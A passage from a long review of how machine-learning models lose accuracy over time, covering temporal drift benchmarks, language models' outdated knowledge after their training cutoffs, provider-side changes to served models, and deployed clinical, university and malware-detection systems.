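On the second dataset, 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, the networks that decayed fastest again tended to be accurate. The task is to predict the number of stars from the text, and performance is measured by mean squared error, averaged so that each star rating counts equally. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, decayed the most. In the worst case, their error rose from about 0.70 to 0.82. The error of simple networks that ignore word order rose less, from about 0.76 to 0.84, but was still larger at the end.

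Holzinger and Colletti write that the ranking of models reverses far enough into the future, with the closest-fitting models ending up among the least accurate. This happened to the recurrent networks trained on the first half of 2014 alone. At the three later launch dates for which the paper gives figures, however, the recurrent networks had lower errors on future reviews than the simple networks.

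The third task is to sort research papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects using their titles and abstracts. Nearly all the models had an average AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98 at launch and lost 0.03 to 0.04. Two frozen models started lower, at about 0.92, and lost 0.07. Here the choice of network made little difference, probably because all the models started from pretrained representations that already captured the topic.

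This drop is much smaller than the 7.8 points that Wild-Time reports for paper titles. Wild-Time uses 172 subjects and measures accuracy. Label shift can lower accuracy but does not affect AUROC. A system that has to pick one of 172 subjects could therefore become clearly less accurate even if its rankings stayed nearly as good.

### Harder data or outdated models?

Iovine and colleagues argue that part of a drop like those in Wild-Time reflects harder data. Besides the ratio described earlier, which compares an old model's accuracy with a newly trained one's, they propose two measures of how long a model lasts:

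- The stability horizon is the longest time for which the ratio M(t, t+h) / M(t+h, t+h) is at least some chosen value δ, where t is the training year and h is the model's age.
- The drift horizon is the age at which a running total of changes in accuracy, |M(t, t+h) − M(t, t)| − ε, first exceeds a threshold λ. The total can't fall below zero, and ε is an allowance for random fluctuation.

On Wild-Time's satellite images, a network updated year by year had an average stability horizon of 5.1 years, with δ set at 0.6. This standard is lenient, since an old model that is right 20% of the time still counts as stable when a new one would be right 32% of the time.

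Iovine and colleagues followed each model for only six years and recorded a drift horizon of 7 whenever it did not cross the threshold. This network's average was 6.4 years, but eight of its ten values are 7s, so in most cases they found no significant drift. They nevertheless interpret the average as drift becoming significant after about six years, and they see a common limit because most other methods had similar values. The drift horizon also counts improvements as drift, because it uses the absolute size of each change.

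Their main evidence that the data got harder is the Yearbook example from around 1970, where the ratio stayed close to 90%. That example used a special method for learning from a stream of data. With ordinary training, the lowest ratio for any launch year was 73.1%, and the lowest average accuracy on later years was 70.3%. Dividing 70.3 by 73.1 gives about 96%, so newly trained ordinary networks must have been at least about that accurate in the year with the lowest ratio, and almost all of the loss came from an outdated model. How much harder the later portraits were therefore depends on the training method.

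On the satellite images, the correction usually makes the loss look larger. With ordinary training, accuracy on later years was 81% of accuracy on the training year, but 75% of a newly trained model's accuracy. One likely reason is that the later years have more images. Wild-Time has 1,455 training images for 2002 and 21,404 for 2012, so a model trained on 2012 alone would benefit from the additional examples even if nothing had changed on the ground. Agarwal and Nenkova avoided this problem by using the same amount of data from each period.

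Averaged over all launch years, ordinary training on Yearbook gave 94.7% accuracy on the training year and 91.8% on the years that followed, a loss of about three points. Wild-Time's single split gave a larger loss of 18.5 points, partly because it tests models up to 43 years after training ends.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) makes a similar correction for language models by subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year. The remaining loss grows with the gap between the training and test years, and it grows faster when the test year comes after the training year.

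### Biomedical text and distance in time

*Time Matters* (Liu, He and Huang, 2024) examined whether performance loss grows steadily with the distance between training and test periods, as it would if aging depended on time alone. The researchers used three biomedical tasks: assigning diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, finding protein names in research abstracts, and answering biomedical questions from a supplied passage. They divided the data for each task into four periods. For each pair of periods, they compared a model trained on one period with a model trained on the test period to measure the adaptation gain, which is the improvement from training on data from the test period.

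For diagnosis codes and protein names, models from another period did significantly worse in almost every comparison. For questions, only three comparisons showed a significant difference, all with older models on newer questions. Losses usually grew with the gap in time, but Liu and colleagues conclude that the gap was not the determining factor.

The clearest exception was the protein task, where the largest loss occurred between data from 2011 and 2009, even though the data ran from 2009 to 2013. The four "periods" in this task are four datasets from research competitions. Two are from 2011, one on infectious diseases and the other on chemical changes to proteins and DNA. A model trained on one topic and tested on another may do badly even if no time has passed, so this task is better evidence about changes of subject than about aging.

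In the diagnosis task, some notes had codes only from an older version of the International Classification of Diseases, and the researchers converted these automatically. The conversion may account for part of the drop in performance between periods.

The similarity between two periods' texts was a better guide to the loss. The correlation between the loss and a measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.86 for diagnosis codes and 0.97 for protein names, but only 0.62 for questions. Counting shared words gave lower correlations. All of these correlations may be inflated because they seem to include each period paired with itself, where the loss is zero by definition and the texts are most alike. The reported significance levels fit 16 pairs, but four periods give only 12 pairs of different periods.

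Liu and colleagues suspected that COVID-19 explained why older models struggled with newer questions. They scored each model's answers to COVID-19 questions from 2021–2023 by their overlap with experts' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model trained on data from 2021–2023 scored 0.419, and the one trained on data from 2019–2020 scored 0.388. The model trained on data from 2013–2015 scored 0.376, higher than the 0.352 of the model trained on data from 2016–2018. Both of those periods predate the disease.

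## Tests of language models on material from after their training

Agarwal and Nenkova found that their pretrained classifiers mostly held up well, but they expected models to deteriorate on questions such as who runs a company. People ask large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude such questions every day. These models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The training cutoff is the date when that collection ends.

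After a model's training cutoff, companies replace their chief executives, legislators amend laws, and people start using new words. A model can also be out of date at its cutoff, because writers have had years to repeat an old fact and perhaps only weeks to mention its replacement.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually declare a single cutoff date for a model's training data, which can be misleading. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when an actor died. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average grade changed abruptly.

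xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024. Its grades then fell sharply, while the share of questions it refused to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. This is consistent with xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024, although Grok-4 answered November 2023 when the researchers asked for its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Its declared cutoff was January 2025, so a user who relied on that date would have overestimated its knowledge of the previous two years. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that different phases of its training may have covered different periods.

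A model may give an answer that used to be right instead of refusing. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Llama 2, using a cutoff of September 2022. Asked for the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Wolf, who held the office at the cutoff, instead of Shapiro. Asked for the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Tuchel, who had already left before the cutoff.

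Checking a model's confidence doesn't help much in finding outdated answers. Across six models, existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 for detecting which facts had changed since the training cutoff, about the same as guessing. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations reached 0.80 to 0.93. Those activations can't contain information from after the cutoff, so the classifier presumably detects signs that a fact is likely to change. In a simulation where users could check only a fifth of the answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for a rule based on how volatile the facts were.

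### Predicting text from later months

Researchers can also measure how well a model predicts later text, without asking it any questions, usually by calculating its perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

In an early demonstration, *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) compared two identical networks trained on equal amounts of text, one with no text from after September 2017 and the other with some from 2018 and 2019. On new articles from those two years, the older model's perplexity was 6% to 16% higher, depending on the collection, and the gap widened with time. Both models predicted the same articles, so this is an adaptation gain. The 16% gap came from a fast-growing collection, where 35% of the newer model's training data was from the test years, compared with 6% in the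 collection with the 6% gap.

The older model did especially badly on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok". Its perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. Making the model larger did not solve the problem, and a model trained on recent data could beat one without it that was 60% larger.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, ran a much larger test with 114 crawls of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on the first crawl, updated it on each later one in turn, and tested the successive versions on pages from earlier, current and later months. The table shows how far perplexity under one of their best updating methods exceeded that of a reference model trained on data from the whole period.

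| Test text | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −0.2% | 1.6% | 16.6% |
| News sites | −0.9% | −0.2% | 10.3% |
| Wikipedia | −0.1% | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 3.7% | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Documentation for PyTorch | 6.0% | 7.3% | 23.9% |
| Documentation for NumPy | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Mathematics answers on Stack Exchange | −1.5% | −1.9% | −1.7% |

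The decline in performance varied greatly by subject. PyTorch and NumPy are both programming libraries, but PyTorch dates from 2016 and was still changing quickly, while NumPy goes back to 1995. The models showed no decline on mathematics by this measure.

The last column averages over gaps of up to eleven years, so it doesn't give a yearly rate. It may also understate aging on new pages, because the researchers removed duplicates only within each month, and a page that stayed online for years could appear in both the training data and a later test set.

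### Updating a model or training it again

Li and colleagues compared continually updating one language model with training a new one from scratch about every two years. Training the seven new models took 1.16 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in total. The continually updated model took 440 billion tokens and 2.6 times less computing, and it did as well or better on almost every measure of performance on web text.

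Half of each month's training text came from the new crawl and half from older ones. Without the older text, the model did slightly better on the current month but worse on earlier ones, where its perplexity was 8.5% above the reference. But including older text hurt performance on later PyTorch documentation, where the excess perplexity was 24% with it and 19% without it. The models trained from scratch also still scored slightly higher on 22 general tests of ability, averaging 50.6 compared with 49.3.

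None of these methods prepared a model for text newer than its training data. On general web pages from later months, the excess was between 16% and 18% for every method, including training from scratch. The main advantage of continual updating is that it takes little enough compute to do often.

### Forecasting the news

A rise in perplexity doesn't necessarily mean a model is less useful, so other researchers test how well models answer questions. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, which uses language models to turn daily news articles into forecasting questions, such as which streaming service will carry a certain film by May 2024. The study used 31,510 questions from 2020 to 2024, about half true-or-false and half multiple-choice with four options.

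Average accuracy across the eight models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice questions. The table gives yearly multiple-choice accuracy for four of them.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
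| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

GPT-4 could answer a question from 2021 by recalling the outcome from its training data, but it had to predict the events of 2024. These falls therefore don't show that the models became worse at forecasting.

The loss of knowledge explains only part of the decline. Between 2021 and 2023, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 14.3 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8.3 points, although both years were before Claude's training cutoff. Dai and colleagues noticed that every model declined faster from around September 2021, and suggest that training data contains more text from before that date. They may be right, but the same pattern would have appeared if the questions had become harder.

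Refusals also lowered some scores. Mixtral 8x7B got only 36% of the true-or-false questions from 2024 right, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it often declined to answer and the researchers counted refusals as wrong.

### Medical guidelines and the missing break

If a model simply lacks information from after its cutoff, its performance should drop sharply at that date. Pęzik and colleagues found roughly this pattern for Grok-4. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) also found that nine models recalled world events from 2015 to 2022 about equally well, but did notably worse on events from 2023 to 2025. Most of the models also refused more often on the later events.

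*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in medicine. Its test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a clinical guideline. The options include the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible alternatives and "I don't know".

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% of the time, and the other two treatments a combined 2.9% of the time, so most of its wrong choices had once been right. Smaller models chose the outdated recommendation more often, about 25% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B.

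Accuracy declined roughly in a straight line with the year of the current guideline, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues think this may be because medical authors have cited older guidelines more often, so training text contains more about them. Another possible reason is that guidelines tend to follow published trials. Training text may include the evidence for a new recommendation even if the guideline appeared after the cutoff, whereas it can't include the outcome of a later election.

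However, the data are too sparse to rule out a break. The questions cover guidelines from 2008 to 2026, with an average of 38 questions per year. At 70% accuracy, a single year's result is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, which could hide a fair-sized drop.

The models were even worse at recalling what older guidelines recommended. When the question specified the earlier guideline, their accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines. Their answers may therefore also be unreliable for a doctor checking whether a treatment in 2015 followed the guidelines of the time.

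### When the earlier answers were memorised

Suppose a model can solve 40% of unfamiliar programming problems and has memorised the solutions to a fifth of those published before its training cutoff. It scores 52% on the older problems (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40%) and 40% on newer ones. The 12-point drop is due to memorisation, since the model's ability to solve unfamiliar problems hasn't changed. Treating 52% as its original ability would be the same mistake as treating a spam filter's accuracy on its training messages as its accuracy at launch.

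In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models with different training cutoffs on questions based on mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. They used a language model to turn theorems from the papers into 1,643 questions, each of which takes more than five steps to solve. On average, the models scored 2.2 percentage points higher on questions from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

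The researchers then removed words from the abstracts of papers in the same collection and asked models to fill in the blanks. This time, three models' accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. With about 2,000 blanks, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results are more convincing on papers from an earlier benchmark, where three other models' accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

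Memorisation is a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues took a model with public training data and asked it about 40 papers known to be among 10,000 of its training documents. They then estimated which of those documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. However, the two kinds of question test different things, and new terms in recent abstracts might be hard to guess even for a model that had memorised nothing.

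An experiment with programming problems avoids this difficulty. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on contest problems published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. The researchers had another model reword the problems without changing their solutions, and the clear drop disappeared.

The memorisation objection matters less for tests of facts, because a fact such as who won an election has to be learned and can't be worked out by reasoning. GPT-4o mini scored 7.6 points lower on questions about news events after its cutoff than on questions about earlier events, and still scored 5.0 points lower when Zhang and colleagues reworded the questions. The questions in Daily Oracle and TempoMed-Bench were also written by models, and accuracy declined on both. The evidence therefore supports a real loss of current knowledge, but gives little reason to think that a fixed model gets worse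 at mathematics or programming in general.

### Giving the model current documents

Many assistants can search the web or a database, which should help with outdated knowledge if they find the right document. Even the older model tested by Lazaridou and colleagues could use new words from its context. Its perplexity on a new word was about 695 the first time the word appeared in an article and 76 the second time, if the first appearance was still within the model's memory.

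On Daily Oracle, most models reached about 90% accuracy when they received the article each question came from. Most still did somewhat worse on more recent articles, which Dai and colleagues attribute to outdated representations of language. They had no newly trained model for comparison, so the decline could also have occurred because the recent articles were harder.

Results were weaker when the system had to find the articles itself. Recent articles raised accuracy, but it still declined, and Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse when the articles were older than its training data.

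On TempoMed-Bench, one search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 points, and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the system retrieved the correct guideline along with other documents and still gave the wrong answer. Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between the sources.

The newest version of a statute is not always the one that applies to a case. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions about German statutes, written with the help of a language model and validated by experts. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on January 1 of that year. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one was available. This was unlawful at the time, but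 a change in August 2017 made it lawful.

Without documents to consult, models did very badly on questions about amendments made after their training cutoffs. Ordinary web search improved results inconsistently and tended to make models apply current law to old cases. Systems that first extracted the date of the events and then supplied only the version of the statute in force on that date did substantially better on every type of question. Prior and colleagues reasonably conclude that legal systems should treat the date as a strict requirement.

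### Changes made by the provider

A model's performance can also change because the company that serves it over the internet has altered the model or the software around it, sometimes without changing the model's name. Users can distinguish this from the effects of a changing world by repeating old questions. If the model does worse on questions it used to answer correctly, and the correct answers haven't changed, the cause is probably a change made by the provider or random variation between answers.

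In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that this was mostly a misreading in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

One task was to say whether a number is prime, and all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Both strategies score about 50% on a balanced test, but on the original test the first scores nearly 100% and the second nearly zero. In the programming task, the original study had marked GPT-4's code as a failure if the answer contained any text besides the code, without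 checking whether the code was correct.

They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence that it had become less capable. The distinction is useful, but a business whose software stops working because of the additional text has a problem either way. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI acknowledged at the time that performance might get worse on some tasks.

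Repeated tests also have to allow for chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in the 2023 study the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, depending on the model. It also describes a more recent case in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can reassign to an updated version. Between the two tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

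Sometimes the fault lies in the machinery that runs the model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced several weeks of complaints about Claude to three bugs:

- One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change on August 29.
- Another occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.
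- A third sometimes discarded the most likely next word, because of a hidden fault in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips.

Anthropic had trouble finding the bugs. Its tests didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

In April 2026, Anthropic explained another wave of complaints, this time about its programming assistant, Claude Code. According to LeadDev's summary, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 to speed up responses. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The company had meant to clear that reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes in *An update on recent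 Claude Code quality reports*. On April 16, the company added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words, which measurably reduced code quality. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that neither the model's parameters nor its API had changed. A researcher who tested Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong, even though Claude Code users were right to complain.

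## Records from systems in use

A replay study uses records that staff have had months to complete and correct, but a live model has only the data that have arrived when it makes a prediction. People may also act on that prediction. Records of live systems can therefore reveal problems that do not appear in replay studies.

### Four clinical systems in one organization

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after launch. During that time nobody changed the models, their input features or the thresholds for acting on their scores. Kopanitsa keeps the systems' names confidential but describes their tasks:

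- System A predicts which hospital patients will move to intensive care within 24 hours.
- System B warns staff in the emergency department and on the wards about patients at risk of sepsis.
- System C helps specialists diagnose outpatients, using laboratory results and other records.
- System D uses CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days.

Each cell of the table gives three values: at validation before launch, in the first six months of use, and after that.

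| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

All four systems got worse. System C's AUROC fell by only 0.02, which could be chance. System D's fell by 0.07, about a fifth of its margin above random guessing.

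By the end, System A's high scores were much too high. If its slope and intercept come from a single fitted equation, about 65% of patients with a score of 80% went on to intensive care, as did about 8% of those with a score of 5%, so its low scores were too low. If Kopanitsa instead fixed the slope at 1 to estimate the intercept, as analysts often do, the scores were too high on average. The paper doesn't say which method it used. This matters to a ward with a low alert threshold, which would get too few alerts in the first case and too many in the second.

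Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than discrimination. Systems A and B support this well. In their first six months, AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its validation value while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. In System D, however, AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in that period, when the slope was still statistically compatible with 1. Kopanitsa also compares the average early changes across systems, −0.11 for the slope and −0.02 for AUROC, but this is less persuasive because the two measures have different scales and the larger number isn't necessarily the larger loss.

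Kopanitsa didn't train new models on recent data, so the study can't measure the adaptation gain. Some of the apparent loss may also have arisen because staff acted on alerts and prevented the predicted events. Kopanitsa acknowledges this possibility but didn't model it.

Each system had to meet acceptance criteria at validation, so selection for lucky validation results could explain part of the early decline, as with the taxi-demand models described earlier. But that luck can't explain why all four systems also did worse after the first six months than during them.

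### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa then looked for changes that accompanied the loss of calibration. For each system, a regression related the calibration slope in each period to several indicators. A coefficient of −0.42 means that the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when an indicator was one standard deviation higher and the others were the same.

| Indicator | System A | System B | System C | System D |
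|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late inputs | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which features were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

In every system, missing and late inputs tracked the loss more closely than demographics did. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending at the time of the prediction, and forms staff had not yet completed. A model that relies on a patient's latest blood pressure has less information if nurses start entering it an hour later, even if the patients are just like those in the training data.

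This explanation is plausible, but the regressions show only associations. Missing inputs became more common over the same months in which calibration got worse, and two quantities that both change steadily will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Kopanitsa's pooled model for all four systems includes a term for time, which should reduce this problem. In further analyses, the inputs usually changed before calibration worsened or at the same time, and the result held when any one system was excluded. However, all four systems belong to the same organization, so a single upgrade to its records software could have delayed inputs to several of them at once. In that case, they are not four independent cases.

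The result for patient characteristics may also be weak because the patients hardly changed. The share of System A's cases that ended in intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Data like these can't show what a large change in the patient population would do, and Kopanitsa warns against concluding that such changes are irrelevant.

### Live data and stored data

A model can also perform worse after launch because its live data differ from the stored data its developers used. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with a University of Michigan model that predicts which hospital patients will develop an infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. They had trained it on a research database that receives hospital records with a delay of a day to a week. Daily predictions need fresher data, so they built a second pipeline that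 delivered current records within eight hours.

The model ran daily from July 2020 to June 2021 and covered 26,864 hospital stays. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the predictions could not affect care. Afterwards, the researchers extracted the same stays from the research database and ran the model on them again. This splits the change in performance into two parts:

total change = change between years, using stored data + change between stored and live data, in the same year

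The table also gives the Brier score, the mean squared error when the outcome is 1 for an infection and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

| Year and data source | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020, stored | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–2021, stored | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–2021, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The model's AUROC fell by 0.011 between the first and last rows, but the drop came from the live pipeline, which lowered it by 0.016, rather than from the model's age. On stored data, AUROC rose by 0.005 from one year to the next. None of these differences is statistically significant, since only 188 patients in the second year had the infection. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the study can't rule out a moderate decline or a moderate improvement.

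The Brier score shows the reverse, with most of the increase coming from the change of year. But the model's risk scores were poor probability estimates from the start. A model that gave every patient a risk of 0.7%, the actual infection rate, would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. Because infections were so rare, the Brier score here mainly reflects how high the model scored patients who never became infected. Those patients' scores had evidently risen, since the Brier score increased.

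Of the model's 8,070 features, 77% differed between the live and stored data on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. For example, doctors often cancel or change a medication order, and the stored record contains only the final version. The two pipelines also processed patients' location codes differently. In the first half of the study, replacing the live medication histories with the stored ones raised AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live pipeline also failed completely on 10 of 356 days.

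Faults like these can be present on the first day of use, so retraining on more recent stored data would not remove them. They may also account for some of the drop Kopanitsa found between validation and early use. The further decline after the first six months is better evidence of change over time, although later changes to the pipelines could have contributed to it.

### A model that stayed accurate for ten months

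A neural network in St. Louis is the clearest example of a live model that did not deteriorate. It predicts how long an operation will last and updates its estimate every minute from medications, vital signs and events such as the insertion of a breathing tube. Jiao and Kannampallil trained it on operations at four hospitals from October 2022 to January 2023, then ran it silently on 62,142 procedures over the next ten months (*Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model*, 2024).

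The model's average error was 27.2 minutes, compared with 51.7 minutes for the hospitals' bias-corrected schedule. This measure extends the ordinary absolute error to forecasts that give a probability for each possible duration. To allow for weeks with harder operations, Jiao and Kannampallil divided the model's error by the schedule's error each week. This ratio stayed between 0.47 and 0.58 and rose by an estimated 0.0003 per week. Over ten months, the rise adds up to about 0.013, which worsens the ratio by roughly 2%.

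The paper gives the confidence interval for the weekly change as 0.0003 to 0.0009. The lower limit is probably missing a minus sign, because adding one would put the estimate in the middle of the interval. With that correction, the data are consistent with both no decline and a loss of up to about 7%.

They also measured the adaptation gain. A second model, trained on operations from May to July 2023, had an average error of 27.41 minutes from August to November, and the original had an average error of 27.62 minutes on the same operations. The gain from newer training data was a reduction in average error of about 13 seconds.

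The task probably helps to explain this stability. Much of the model's advantage came from recognizing when an operation was almost over, from signs such as the anesthetist giving a drug to reverse muscle relaxation. These signs change little from year to year. The model was also trained on the same live data feed that it later used, so it avoided the mismatch that Ötles and colleagues found. Jiao and Kannampallil suggest that annual retraining would be enough, which is reasonable, though ten months of data can't show what happens in the second year.

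### Cardiac surgery in the United Kingdom

A retrospective study of British heart surgery covers many more hospitals, but no surgeon used the models it tested. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used records of 227,087 operations at 42 hospitals. They trained five new models to predict death in hospital, using operations from 2012 to 2016, and tested them on operations from January 2017 to March 2019.

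AUROC declined for all five models. Based on straight-line fits, the loss over the 27 months was about 0.01 for a random forest, 0.02 for gradient boosting and 0.04 for a neural network. The average gap between predicted and observed death rates, a measure of calibration, hardly changed for the four best-calibrated models. This doesn't contradict Kopanitsa, who measured calibration slopes. The average gap will usually be small, even if the slope is poor, when fewer than 3% of patients die and most predictions are close to zero.

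The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for the decline in AUROC, but these seem to overstate the evidence. The test data include only about 70 deaths a month, so a single month's AUROC is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. A loss of 0.01 over 27 months could easily be due to chance. The p-values may be so small because the analysis treated 1,000 random resamplings of the same operations as new data.

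Dong and colleagues also tested EuroSCORE II, a risk score that surgeons already use, and found that it did worst. But the paper's figures for this score can't all be right. It reports an average prediction of about 3%, an actual death rate of 2.8%, and an average calibration error of 36 percentage points, which is impossible with predictions that low. The researchers may have made a mistake in processing the scores, so the paper is weak evidence about how EuroSCORE II has aged.

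For their main result, Dong and colleagues combined five measures of performance into one number. A reviewer objected that the five measure entirely different things, which makes the combination hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues replied in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* (2024) that a single number makes it easier to rank models. The reviewer also asked whether the decline mattered clinically. To address this, they extended the straight-line trends from 27 months of data by almost 11 more years, to January 2030. By then, the neural network's net benefit, a measure that weighs correct decisions against false alarms, would have fallen from 0.904 to 0.881.

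### A student-risk model with a misleading launch score

A university service had one of the largest reported drops in model performance outside medicine. Siberian Federal University launched the service, Pythia, in 2023 to warn staff about students who are likely to fail at least one course that semester. Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov examined its models in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success* (2025).

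One model uses background information and past grades to flag students likely to fail. A second refines its predictions with weekly data from the university's online course platform, such as clicks and current marks. The researchers used 2022 data to train separate versions of the second model for the fall and spring semesters. The fall version's recall, or the share of failing students it flagged, fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.58 in fall 2023.

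Kustitskaya and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned details of the training data that do not recur. The first figure comes from cross-validation on the training year, before the model was applied to any new students. The fall 2024 result supports their conclusion, because recall rose to 0.69, whereas aging would probably have lowered it further.

The structure of the data may explain the score of 0.99. Each student has one record per week, and all of a student's records have the same final result. If the cross-validation used some of a student's weeks for training and others for testing, the model could score well just by recognizing students. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers kept each student's weeks together.

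The online data had also changed. A separate classifier identified the year a record came from with precision and recall above 0.97. Clicks and marks depend heavily on how instructors design their online courses, and more than half of the courses had an online version in only 5 of the university's 21 schools. But the classifier's results don't show how much of the lost recall the change in inputs caused. A reviewer of Kustitskaya and colleagues asked for a comparison with simpler models, such as logistic regression, to see how much the model's complexity contributed, but the published version doesn't include one.

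The model based on past grades got only slightly worse from 2022 to 2024. Its main weakness was with first-year students in the fall, when its weighted F1 score was 16% to 20% lower for them than for older students. New students have no university grades yet, so many of the model's most important inputs are missing. The difference disappeared each spring, after their first exams.

### Malware, fraud and customer churn

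Many operators use models with a fixed alert threshold, and some replays from other industries test them that way. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware detector learned from three months of dated files and then classified files from each later month. Its AUROC never fell below 0.998. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but it flagged 0.62% in the worst month. At that rate, a company that scans a million harmless files a day would get 6,200 false alarms a day instead of the expected 1,000.

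New kinds of malware were a second problem. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of these files, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of files from familiar families. In the last two months, the detector caught 96.2% of all malware, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5%. The old detector missed more than seven times as many malicious files, despite its excellent AUROC.

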